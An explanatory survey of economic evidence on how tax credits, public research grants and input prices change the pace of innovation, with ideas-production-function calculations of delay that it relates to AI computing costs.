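# How strongly funding, input prices and regulation move the pace of innovation, and what this implies for AI

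## What does a faster or slower pace of innovation mean, and how is it measured?

Innovation is the creation of new products, processes and methods and their introduction into use. Its pace depends partly on governments, which pay for some research, tax or subsidise the rest, approve new products, and can make inputs such as fuel or computer chips expensive or hard to get. Economists have spent decades estimating how strongly invention responds to changes in funding, input prices and regulation, mostly in drugs, energy, farming and manufacturing. Their estimates are also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI developers buy research inputs, above all computing power, in markets that governments can tax, cap or restrict. Using the estimates requires first defining "slower", because a policy might lead firms to file fewer patents without delaying any product, or it might delay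 every product by three years without changing the later pace.

### Elasticities and the price of research

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. If the price of research falls by 10 percent and firms respond by doing 15 percent more of it, the elasticity of research with respect to its price is −1.5, which economists often report without the minus sign. If 10 percent more research then yields 5 percent more patents, the elasticity of patents with respect to research is 0.5. Multiplying the 15 percent increase in research by 0.5 gives about 7.5 percent more patents from the price cut. *Taxation and Innovation* (Akcigit and Stantcheva, 2020) calls the response of firms and inventors a behavioural elasticity and the response of invention to their efforts a technological one. When the technological elasticity is small, a subsidy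 can raise research spending a great deal and invention very little. Simple multiplication is inaccurate for large changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving research multiplies patents by 0.5 to the power 0.5, or 0.71, so patents fall by 29 percent rather than the 25 percent that simple multiplication gives.

The price in these studies is usually the user cost of research: what a firm pays for one more unit of research after taxes, credits and financing costs. Economists treat the results of research as an asset that loses value over time, and a common way to write its yearly cost is

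user cost = (r + d) × (1 − z) / (1 − t)

where r is the interest rate, d the yearly loss of value, t the tax rate on profits, and z the tax saved through deductions and credits per dollar of research. Take r at 5 percent, d at 15 percent and t at 25 percent. A firm that deducts all its research at once has a z of 0.25, the tax terms cancel, and a dollar's worth of research costs 20 cents a year. This cancelling is why a profit tax with full deduction should, in theory, leave research decisions alone. A 10 percent credit on top lifts z to 0.35 and cuts the user cost to 17.3 cents, or by 13 percent. If the interest rate instead rose from 5 to 10 percent, the cost would go from 20 to 25 cents, so dear money can easily outweigh a generous credit.

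The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative price changes, and much of the effect of a tax or cap on a single input depends on it. If a laboratory's robots become 10 percent more expensive relative to its technicians, and it uses 5 percent fewer robots per technician as a result, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, the laboratory needs robots and technicians in a fixed ratio, so a shortage of robots leaves technicians idle. Above one, the laboratory cuts its use of robots enough that they take up a smaller share of its budget despite their higher price.

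### What researchers count

Nobody observes ideas directly, so every study relies on a stand-in.

Research spending and the number of researchers measure effort, not results. Spending also mixes quantity with price. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production*, scientists' pay rises when many firms hire at once, so a doubled budget buys less than double the research. Dividing spending by wages helps, though the last scientist hired may be less productive than the average one. Firms can also relabel ordinary engineering as research to claim a tax credit. Headcounts avoid the price problem but leave out equipment and computing.

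Patents are the most common measure of output, because patent offices date, classify and publish them. They miss innovations that firms keep secret, and the share they miss varies widely by industry. In figures from 1998 that Akcigit and Stantcheva cite, firms patented 79.2 percent of innovations in pharmaceuticals but only 8.1 percent in textiles, where most innovations are changes in process that a firm can keep secret. A reform that persuades firms to patent what they used to conceal will therefore raise the patent count even if they invent no more than before. Patent subsidies also distort the count. Local governments in China long paid firms to file patents, which gave firms a reason to file ones of little technical worth.

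Citation-weighted patent counts correct for some of this by giving more weight to patents that later patents cite. Citations track economic value and importance for later invention, but they take years to accumulate, so the measure undervalues recent inventions. Citing habits also vary between fields.

Counts of new products come closer to what buyers care about, but an unweighted count treats a minor product the same as a major one. In the *Online Appendix* to their study of research productivity, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) report that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed very little trend from 1970 to 2015, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. They doubt that such counts measure the output of ideas, and rely mainly on death rates from particular diseases instead.

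The broadest measure of the pace of innovation is growth in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given bundle of labour, capital and other inputs. Statisticians infer it from a model, and the estimate depends on which model they use. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6 percent a year and one close to zero. Productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to invention. It fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, and Jones (2022) reasons in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that these countries cannot have lost ideas, so their labour and capital must have been increasingly misallocated.

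### Two research designs

Even a perfect measure of the pace of innovation would not show a policy's effect, because governments often change taxes in response to changes in the economy, which also affect invention.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose one province introduces a research credit and patents per firm there rise from 10 to 14, while in a neighbouring province without the credit they rise from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of the credit is two patents per firm, and the other two are attributed to whatever moved both provinces. This assumes that the two provinces would have followed parallel trends without the credit, which researchers check by looking at the years before it. The estimate is wrong if the policy also affects the comparison group. If firms respond only by moving laboratories across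 the border, patents rise in one province and fall in the other, and the estimate counts the shift twice although the country has gained nothing.

Regression discontinuity compares units just above and just below a cut-off in a rule. An agency might fund every grant application that scores 80 or more. Applicants with 79 and 81 points are probably much alike, so a jump in later patents at exactly 80 is good evidence that the money caused it. The design fails if applicants or officials can manipulate which side of the cut-off a score falls on. The result also holds only near the cut-off. The effect of funding a marginal applicant may be very different from the effect of funding a brilliant one, or of doubling the agency's budget.

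### The ideas production function

Both designs usually cover a few years and a few thousand firms. To get from there to the long-run pace of a technology, economists use an ideas production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research inputs and from the stock of what is already known. The standard version goes back to work that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

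dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^l

A is the level of technology, E the research input and k a constant. The exponent l measures how much extra research at one moment adds. At l = 1 twice the research brings twice the progress, and below 1 some of the researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder each further proportional improvement becomes as technology advances. (Many papers write λ and β for l and b.) Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

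g_A = k × A^(−b) × E^l

For this rate to hold steady, the two terms on the right have to offset each other. A^(−b) shrinks at b times the growth rate of technology, and E^l grows at l times the growth rate of research. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (l/b) × g_E

So when b is above zero, progress gradually slows unless research input keeps growing. In Paul Romer's earlier 1990 model, b is zero, so a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever.

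The two versions have different implications for policy. In Romer's version, a lasting change in research effort permanently changes the growth rate. Jones (1995) tested this prediction in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* and found no large, lasting changes in US growth rates. If such models are right, either the factors that drive growth in them never changed for long or their changes happened to cancel out. Jones concluded that many models of this kind are inconsistent with the evidence.

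The best-known measurement of b is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then compared that number with the rate of progress in several industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, but productivity growth did not speed up, which implies a b of 3.1 if l is 1. Growth rates alone determine the ratio l/b, but not l and b separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives the estimate for an l of three quarters, which lowers b to 2.4 but only changes the ratio from 0.32 to 0.31.

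A higher b means that it takes more research to keep up the same growth rate once technology has doubled. With b at 3 and l at 1, it takes eight times as much. For chips, Jones gives a b of about 0.2, which means 15 percent more research. Chip research became 18 times less productive, but over a period in which density doubled about twenty times. For corn and soybeans, b is around 6 or 7.

Bloom and colleagues find that economy-wide research productivity still falls by more than 4 percent a year when they use either of two other wage series. There are exceptions. In cotton, for example, research productivity rose under one of two definitions of the relevant research. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Matt Clancy describes a replication of the firm-level results that found a similar decline in Germany and a steeper one in China.

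*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, May 2026) seriously challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It links US patents to census records of all private firms with employees over 45 years. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The elasticity of a firm's patents with respect to its research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48, and the pattern was the same for patents that were highly cited or marked a technical break. Patents per research dollar fell among stock-market companies, so earlier work on those companies had missed a growing part of American invention. The elasticities show association rather than cause, and patents cover only some ideas. However, the link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, which counts against the suspicion that firms now patent trivial ideas.

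Both sets of findings can be true. Firms may turn money into patents as well as ever while the economy gets less growth from those patents, for instance because firms now gain less from one another's inventions, a possibility that Fort and colleagues raise. In that case, the usual estimates of b reflect both the difficulty of finding ideas and other factors that slow growth.

### Level effects, growth effects and delay

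For the question of delay, the dispute over b turns out to matter less than one would expect. The equation has an exact solution, which Erdil and colleagues write out:

A(t)^b = A(0)^b + b × k × (the sum of E^l from date 0 to date t)

In this model, an industry's level of technology depends only on the total research it has accumulated. If a policy delays when the industry reaches a given total, it delays the corresponding level of technology by the same amount of time.

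Suppose an ordinary industry's research input grows by 4 percent a year, with l at 1 and b at 3. Its technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, and its research input doubles every 17.3 years (ln 2 divided by 0.04). A new tax then permanently halves the input, which keeps growing by 4 percent a year from the lower level. Each year, the industry now does as much research as it would have done 17.3 years earlier without the tax. The research done before the tax matters less and less over time, so in the long run both the industry's cumulative research and its technology are 17.3 years behind where they would have been.

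The same result follows from the steady path. Halving E multiplies A by 2^(−l/b). Technology grows at (l/b) × g_E, so it recovers that loss in ln 2 / g_E years, and l/b cancels. A higher b shrinks the gap in the level of technology (21 percent in this example) but also slows the growth that closes it. In general, a cut that leaves a share f of the input delays technology by ln(1/f) / g_E years, so a 10 percent cut sets this industry back 2.6 years.

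Economists call this a level effect, a one-time shift that delays progress by a fixed time but eventually leaves it growing as fast as before. The shift can take decades. In the example, growth drops at once from 1.33 to 0.67 percent a year and takes 27 years to climb halfway back. Level effects can also be large. Jones attributes more than 80 percent of growth in US income per person since the 1950s to changes that can have only level effects, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

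A growth effect is a lasting change in the speed of progress, so that the delay keeps widening. Suppose that a different rule leaves this year's research alone but halves its growth, from 4 to 2 percent a year. Progress then slides towards 0.67 percent a year and stays there, and the delay eventually lengthens by half a year with every year that passes. Early on, though, this is much the milder of the two policies:

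| Years after the change | Delay if research input halves | Delay if its growth rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 20 | 8.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 50 | 14.2 years | 12.8 years |
| 100 | 16.9 years | 34.4 years |

The lines cross after about 55 years. In a field whose research input doubles every year instead of every 17 years, the same effects play out about 17 times faster. Halving the input sets the field back by at most one year, and a growth effect exceeds that delay after just over three years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same equation to AI, with computing power as E.

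The delay caused by a temporary cut in research shrinks over time. If the industry halves its research for five years and then returns to its old path, it is 2.4 years behind when the cut ends but only 1.0 year behind twenty years later, because the lost research is by then small compared with the research done since.

These figures depend on which research E includes, because industries borrow ideas from each other and from abroad. If a country that does a third of the world's research in a field halves its own, the world total falls by a sixth, and the eventual delay is 4.6 years rather than 17.3, as long as ideas cross borders freely. The equation also fits history loosely. Erdil and colleagues tried it on several fields and often found that no available measure of research input explained progress significantly better than assuming that research had no effect (l = 0). They attribute this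 to poor data and poorly chosen inputs. It is hard to believe that research has no effect, but the result is a reason to treat the delays above as rough estimates.

### Rate and direction

Policy changes which technologies people work on, as well as how fast technology advances. The discussion so far has covered only the pace. If a carmaker files 100 patents on petrol engines and 20 on batteries, then 80 and 40 after a fuel tax, its total is still 120. Counting only engine patents would show a 20 percent slowdown, and counting only battery patents would show a doubling. Akcigit and Stantcheva separate the effect of taxes on the amount of research from their effect on the choice between clean and dirty technologies and between basic and applied research.

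A change in the direction of research can also look like a change in its productivity. Breeding pest-resistant corn saves farmers money on pesticide but adds little to yield, so the work looks unproductive if progress is measured by yield. Clancy calculated that, to explain the falling productivity of corn research, the share of research aimed at yield would need to have dropped by 83 to 95 percent since around 1970. He finds a drop that large implausible but thinks some drop is likely.

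## How much more research do firms do when research gets cheaper?

Tax relief made up about 55 percent of government support for business research in 2021 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025, *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*). The two common forms are a credit, which takes a share of research spending off a firm's tax bill, and a super-deduction, which lets the firm deduct more than it spent from its taxable income. Both lower the user cost of research, so economists can observe how firms respond to its price when the rules change.

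### How a credit changes the price

A tax credit can cut the price of research by much less than its headline rate. In 1981, the US Congress introduced a credit of 25 percent on research spending above a base, normally the firm's average spending over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earned 25 cents immediately. But *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (Rao 2016) explains that it also raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which cost the firm 8.3 cents of credit per year. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the firm kept only 1.4 of its 25 cents. A firm that was below its base in 1981 but expected to exceed it later got nothing for the extra dollar and still lost future credits. In a sample of firms that Rao matched to their tax returns, 46 percent faced a negative credit rate that year.

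Congress removed most of this problem in 1989 by tying the base to a firm's research and sales in the mid-1980s. Credits on all research, such as the British one, avoid the problem entirely. But they mostly pay for research that firms would have done anyway, as Hall (2019) points out in *Tax Policy for Innovation*.

A credit is also worth less to a firm with no profits to tax. In *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) calculate that tax rules gave the average US firm 41 cents of benefits per dollar of research between 2012 and 2016. After allowing for delays in using them, the benefits were worth 36 cents on average, and 23 cents to young, small, loss-making firms. Some countries therefore pay the credit in cash, and the Netherlands instead lowers the payroll charges on research staff.

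### From a weak response to a strong one

Hall and van Reenen (1999) reviewed the evidence in *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* and concluded that a dollar of tax credit leads to about a dollar of extra research. Until the 1990s, most economists had thought that tax credits did little for research. Hall and van Reenen traced this belief to studies that used data only up to 1983. Firms had barely had time to adjust by then, and the base rule had removed most of the incentive. With an elasticity of 0.6, the actual credit rates of 1981 and 1982 should have raised research by only 2.1 and 2.3 percent, about what the early surveys found. Later studies of the 1980s put the elasticity at about one or higher.

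Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen (2002) compared countries between 1979 and 1997. They used only the part of the user cost that comes from taxes, because interest rates, the other main part, tend to be high when firms are doing more research for other reasons. Their preferred estimates, which Rao cites, are an elasticity of 0.14 in the short run and 1.09 in the long run. If research closes a constant share of the remaining gap to its long-run level each year, these estimates imply a share of 13 percent, so half the response takes five years and nine-tenths takes seventeen. The long-run figure depends heavily on this estimated speed. If firms closed 20 percent of the gap each year, the same short-run elasticity would imply a long-run elasticity of only 0.7.

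Rao used confidential US tax returns from 1981 to 1991, which show the credit rate each firm faced. Simply comparing credit rates with research would be misleading, because a firm's credit rate depends on how much research it does. Rao therefore took each firm's spending from two years earlier and calculated how much changes in the tax rules alone would have altered its user cost. On this measure, a 10 percent fall in the user cost raised the average firm's ratio of research to sales by 19.8 percent, an elasticity of about 2. Without the correction, the estimate was a third as large.

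This result fits some firms much better than others. Rao found that small firms increased their research strongly at first, then partly reversed the increase. Among firms that reported research every year, the elasticity was 1.2, but the margin of error included zero. The result also describes the average firm, whereas the top 1 percent of firms did 71 percent of the research in the sample, so a country's total research could respond much less.

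### Research that moves instead of growing

A firm can also respond to a tax credit by moving its research. Daniel Wilson (2009) studied US states, many of which offer their own credits, and found elasticities that Rao gives as 0.17 in the short run and 0.68 in the long run. But research in a state also fell when other states cut their taxes on it, by nearly as much as it rose when the state cut its own. So most of the research a state gained came from other states, and state credits had close to zero effect on the national total.

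Moving a laboratory to another country is harder than moving it to the next state, so a national tax credit should create more new research than a state one. Companies can move patents and the income from them across borders more easily than laboratories. Hall describes a common arrangement in which a company transfers its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pays the subsidiary royalties. A tax change can therefore reduce a country's patent income without changing where scientists work.

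### The British size threshold

The clearest evidence comes from a British reform of August 2008, which Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) studied in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*. Britain gave small and medium-sized firms a larger tax deduction for research than large firms, and small and medium-sized firms that made losses could receive it in cash. The reform doubled the limits on assets, sales and staff for qualifying as small or medium-sized, with the asset limit rising from €43 million to €86 million. The user cost of research fell from 0.19 to 0.15 for firms that newly qualified and hardly changed for firms that were still too large.

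A 2022 version of *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms whose 2007 assets were just below €86 million with firms just above. Its main sample has 5,744 firms with assets between €61 million and €111 million. Firms could not change their 2007 assets after the reform, and the data show no bunching below the new limit. No other government programme used the same limit, so a jump at that point is hard to attribute to anything other than the reform.

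From 2009 to 2011, firms just below the limit spent about £63,000 a year more on research than firms just above it. The average before the reform had been £74,000. From 2009 to 2013, they also filed 0.052 more patents a year, compared with an average of 0.066 before the reform. Both averages are low because most firms in the sample did no research. The gap in patents was still there in 2015. The extra patents were no worse than the others, judging by how many were filed at major foreign offices or cited often.

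Having assets below the limit raised a firm's chance of qualifying by only about 35 percentage points, because sales and staff also counted. Dividing the 0.052 extra patents a year by 0.353 gives 0.147 extra patents a year for a firm that actually moved to the better rate, which more than triples its patenting. Measured from the midpoint between the old and new levels, patenting rises 106 percent when the user cost falls 27 percent, an elasticity of 3.9. The same calculation for research spending gives 4.1.

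These central estimates are uncertain, so the lower bounds are a safer guide. The published paper rules out a patent elasticity below 2 at the 5 percent level, and the 2022 version rules out a research elasticity below 1.4. The estimates also changed between drafts. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) first put the research elasticity at 2.6, and a 2020 draft could rule out only values below 1.1. The researchers separately estimate that 1 percent more research leads to about 0.5 percent more patents. Combined with a research elasticity of 4.1, that implies a patent elasticity of about 2, half the direct estimate.

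The study also tested for spillovers by looking at firms that patented in the same narrow field as a firm near the limit. Across all fields, it found no measurable effect on these neighbours. In fields with fewer than 200 firms, where one firm's research can matter to the others, neighbours filed more patents. The effect on each neighbour was 22 to 40 percent of the effect on the patents of the firm near the limit. If a firm has dozens of neighbours, their combined gain would be implausibly large, so this is better evidence that spillovers exist than of their size.

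Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think these firms responded so strongly because many of them had good projects but could not pay for them. Banks are reluctant to lend for research because most of the money goes on salaries, which leaves little for the bank to seize if the firm defaults. The reform clearly raised patenting in industries where firms held little cash relative to their capital, but had no significant effect in cash-rich industries. For a firm short of money, tax relief provides cash as well as lowering the price of research, and the estimated elasticity includes both effects. The financial crisis, which began as the reform took effect, may have made cash unusually valuable, although the reform's effect on patents lasted long after the crisis.

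The result depends on a small number of firms. Only 259 firms in the sample reported any research in the three years around the reform. The sample covers about 5 percent of British business research. Nearly all the response came from firms that already did research.

### Why national totals respond less

Studies of whole countries usually find elasticities of about 0.5, far below the firm-level results. To explain this gap, Appelt and colleagues used official data on firms in 19 OECD countries from 2000 to 2021. They grouped firms by country, industry and size, and tracked how research changed when tax rules altered its price for one group.

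Many firms never claim the relief, which explains part of the gap. In the average country and industry, fewer than half of the firms that do research receive it. Studies that assume every firm receives it overstate the price cut and so understate the response to it. Correcting for this raised the estimated elasticities by about 60 percent.

The rest comes from differences between firms. For small and medium-sized firms that spend relatively little on research, the elasticity was above 1.5. It was 1.1 lower for large firms and 0.8 lower for research-intensive ones, so it was about zero for large, research-intensive firms. Such firms do much of the research and receive much of the tax relief. In the United States, companies with at least 250 employees did 88 percent of business research in 2020. For all firms together, the elasticity was 0.5, and a dollar of tax relief led to about 60 cents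 of extra research. *R&D Tax Credits across the European Union* (Jacquet and Robin, 2021) found a somewhat larger effect in eight countries, generally close to one unit of research per unit of credit.

Large firms take longer to adjust than small ones, but this doesn't fully explain their weaker response, because Appelt and colleagues found much smaller elasticities for them even in the long run. The difference between large and small firms also appeared only for salaries and materials, not for machinery and buildings. A small firm can offer machinery and buildings to a bank as security, so this again suggests that access to cash matters.

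### Relabelling

The estimates measure what firms report as research, and a tax credit gives firms a reason to report more. Hall and van Reenen cite a survey in which the share of research that qualified for the US credit grew sharply between 1980 and 1981, then more slowly. Laboratories rarely change that fast, so some of the jump probably reflected changes in accounting. Rao likewise found that firms responded largely by raising qualified spending, and part of that increase was a shift from other kinds of research.

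The best measurement of relabelling comes from China, which cut the profit tax for firms whose reported research spending reached a set share of their sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that real research rose, but that about 30 percent of the reported increase was other spending relabelled as research. If the same proportion of the increase were relabelled elsewhere, a measured elasticity of 1.5 would mean a true one of about 1. However, the Chinese rule gave firms an unusually strong incentive to relabel, because a firm that fell slightly short of the threshold lost the whole tax cut.

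If British firms had relabelled other spending as research, their other spending categories would have fallen at the €86 million limit, but Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no such drop. The rise in patents is stronger evidence that firms did more research, because a firm cannot create a patent by reclassifying salaries. A firm could use the extra cash to patent old ideas, but that would not explain extra patents seven years later.

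Other studies leave taxes out and measure how research responds to ordinary changes in its price, which give firms no reason to relabel other spending as research. Hall and van Reenen cite estimates from such studies of 0.13 in the short run and 0.5 in the long run. They put limited trust in these estimates because the price index hardly varied except for a smooth trend, and much of the data came from the 1950s and 1960s.

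### Do subsidies go to scientists' pay?

Even when firms report their research spending honestly, the figures can overstate the extra research if scientists' pay rises. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly. He argued that ignoring this could make research policy look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it was.

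The size of the problem depends on how much the supply of researchers grows when pay rises. If firms' demand for research has an elasticity of 1, the supply of researchers has an elasticity of 0.5, and a subsidy covers 10 percent of the cost, then pay rises by about 6.7 percent and the amount of research by only 3.3 percent. Research spending rises by 10 percent, so an elasticity estimated from spending would be 1, three times the true response of the amount of research. With a supply elasticity of 2, the amount of research would rise by 6.7 percent.

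Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reply that inventors move easily between countries, which makes their supply to Britain more elastic, and that higher pay alone would not have produced more patents. Both points are fair, but the second has little bearing on a nationwide subsidy. A reform that affects a few hundred firms cannot raise scientists' pay much across the country, so those firms can hire from everyone else. When all firms get the subsidy, they compete for the same people. This is another reason to expect a smaller response nationally than at the firm level, at least until universities train more researchers.

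### The US deduction rule of 2022

Most of this evidence comes from tax cuts, but from 2022 the United States taxed research more heavily. A 2017 tax law had scheduled the end of immediate deduction for research spending, mainly to meet budget targets, and many companies expected Congress to repeal the provision before it took effect. Congress did not repeal it, so firms had to spread the deduction for domestic research over six tax years, with 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and 10 percent in the sixth.

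*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) gives the example of a firm that spends $304 million on research. The firm used to save $63.8 million in tax in the year it spent the money. Under the new rule it saves $6.4 million in the first year, and the present value of all its savings is $53.0 million. Putting these figures into the user-cost formula gives a rise of about 4.5 percent in the price of research. The firm's first-year tax savings fall by much more, $57.4 million, which is about 19 percent of its research spending.

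Cowx and colleagues measured the effect by comparing companies whose financial years end in different months. The rule first applied to companies whose year ended in December 2022, while those whose year ended between September and November were still exempt. Compared with the exempt companies, the affected ones cut research by 4.5 percent on average, which implies an elasticity of about 1. The most research-intensive companies cut it by 11.6 percent, or $18.0 billion in total, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. For comparison, US corporations deducted $327 billion of research in 2021.

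The large cut by research-intensive companies seems to contradict the near-zero response that Appelt and colleagues found for large firms of this kind. Cash is the most likely explanation, since companies that had trouble raising money cut research, while those with ample funds largely maintained it and spent less on share buybacks and equipment instead. The estimate also covers only one year, and it has changed since Cowx and colleagues (2024) put the total cut at $12.2 billion. It may understate the lasting effect, because many managers expected a late repeal and the exempt companies knew that the change would apply to them within months.

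The rule seems unlikely to be the main cause of the half a million technology job losses that an article in Quartz linked to it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that affected companies reduced their research staff, but the average cut was 4.5 percent, and there was little change at companies that had plenty of cash. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which made research more expensive for everyone.

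Congress restored immediate deduction in a law of 4 July 2025, for tax years beginning after 2024. According to Bloomberg Law (2026), companies can also claim their remaining deductions from 2022 to 2024 sooner. Companies must still spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years, so the law now favours moving laboratories to the United States. The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, cautions that less research abroad may also reduce American production and investment.

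### A plausible range

The elasticity varies across firms. The ranges below are judgements based on the studies above, and they apply once firms have had several years to adjust. In the first year or two, the national elasticity is more likely to be between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Firms affected | Elasticity of research | Effect of a 10 percent rise in the user cost |
|---|---|---|
| All firms in a country | 0.3 to 1, most likely about 0.5 | 3 to 9 percent less research |
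| Small firms and others short of cash | 1.5 to 4 | 13 to 32 percent less |
| Large research-intensive firms with ample cash | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 5 percent less |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a permanent 10 percent rise in the user cost reduces national research by about 5 percent. If research input normally grows by 4 percent a year, this eventually delays technology by a little over a year. In a field where research input doubles every year, the same cut delays it by less than a month. The delay is shorter if some of the research moves abroad and its results remain available.

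The largest AI developers are research-intensive, which suggests they respond weakly to price as long as they have money. A developer that relies on investors to cover its losses may respond more like a firm short of cash. None of these studies covers a doubling or tripling of the price of research, so the ranges are least reliable for very heavy taxes.

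## How much invention does public research money buy?

Tax credits leave the choice of projects to firms, but governments also pay for research directly, through grants, contracts and their own laboratories. Much of this work has no immediate commercial use. Public money adds less research if it crowds out private spending. If an agency spends $10 million on a project and a company cancels its own $10 million plan to do the same work, total research does not change. Public research can also crowd in private research, for instance when a university discovery gives a company something worth developing. Sceptics suspect that crowding out is severe. Cato Institute (2026) asks whether medicine would have advanced faster if the US government had never spent its research money.

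### Health grants and private patents

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of research and paid for 28 percent of American medical research in 2008. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traces NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 through the publications the grants supported to the patents of private firms.

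Both the NIH and companies favour fields that look promising, so comparing fields that got more money with fields that got less would be misleading. The study therefore uses a quirk in the NIH's rules. Committees of scientists, each covering a topic such as cell signalling, score and rank applications. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a disease area such as cancer, must fund applications in order of their rank within their own committee until its budget runs out. A proposal ranked third in a committee with weak applications beats one ranked fourth in a committee with strong applications, even if the fourth-ranked proposal is better. Close to the cut-off, luck largely determines which research areas get money.

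Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off and assumed that half would win funding by chance alone. In their simplified example, cancer research on cell signalling has five applications of $2 million each near the cut-off, so it can expect $5 million. The institute funds two of them, leaving the area $1 million short. Cancer research on tumour physiology also has five, but gets three funded and ends up $1 million ahead. These gains and shortfalls do not predict an area's funding in the years before or after, as they would if they reflected the area's promise.

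An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or one for every $3.7 million. The margin of error runs from about zero to five patents. The central estimate corresponds to an elasticity of 0.44. A comparison that controls for many differences between areas but does not rely on windfalls gives a somewhat larger estimate of 3.6 patents.

To test for crowding out, the study counted all private patents in the same intellectual area, including those that cite no NIH research. The total rose by at least as much as the number of patents citing NIH research, whereas it would have stayed flat if public money had only replaced private money. Some of the gain could still come from research that firms moved from other areas. About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, so studies limited to one disease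 miss much of the benefit.

### Grants to small companies

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives companies about $150,000 to test an idea, and winners can then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) studied the Department of Energy's part of the programme, where each competition averages 11 applicants and fewer than two awards. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many awards there will be, so Howell could use a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms ranked just above the cutoff for an award with firms ranked just below it.

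The draft *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014) found that winning the first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent. Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), found that it also raised citation-weighted patents by about 250 percent from an average of 12. The effect was larger for young firms and for firms with few patents, and it shrank by 20 percent with each previous grant a firm had won.

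The second grant, nearly seven times as large, only doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20. Per dollar, its effect was about a tenth of the first grant's, and this estimate may be too high because the competitions were too small to compare firms just above and below the cut-off. One reason for the weak effect is that many of the best firms did not apply. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40 percent of first-round winners did not apply for the second grant, and that a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. They were probably deterred by the programme's conditions, which barred firms from changing their business strategy or being majority-owned by investors.

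Much of the money behind the 30 citation-weighted patents came from investors that the winners later attracted, so we can't conclude that $150,000 of public money would buy that many wherever it is spent. If some of these investors would otherwise have backed a losing applicant, the country gained less than the comparison of winners and losers suggests. On average, the grants did not crowd out private investment, but they did among larger firms that won many of them.

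The terms of a grant can matter as much as the amount. The US Air Force ran conventional competitions on narrowly specified topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, and open ones in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and three co-authors found that winning an open competition raised patenting, venture investment and the military's use of the technology, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on any of these.

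### Defence research and private spending

Defence budgets are useful for studying crowding out across industries because they often change for military reasons that have little to do with an industry's prospects. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, used these changes to study industries in OECD countries and firms in France. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10 percent, privately funded research there rose by 5 to 6 percent. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), which summarises an earlier draft, puts this at 52 cents of private research per public dollar. Private research in the same industry also rose abroad.

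The percentage is hard to apply elsewhere. In an industry where firms spend nine times as much on research as the government does, it would imply about $5 of new private research for each public dollar, which is difficult to believe. The estimate is more credible in industries where the government already pays for a large share of the research.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) followed the response in the United States for longer. In the December 2025 version, private research capital (the accumulated value of past research spending, less what has become obsolete) rises by up to 85 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital, peaking after about five years. It then falls, and ends up as much as 88 cents below where it would have been. For other government research, the gain is at most 20 cents. Defence research therefore seems to attract private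 money for some years, but it is doubtful whether the effect lasts.

### From a budget vote to higher productivity

The same study measures how public research affects the whole economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens identified 257 large changes in the research budgets of five US agencies between 1947 and 2019, and read budget documents, speeches and committee reports to find the reasons for each. They discarded 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus, and kept those made for other reasons, such as the space race. Then they tracked productivity for 15 years after each change.

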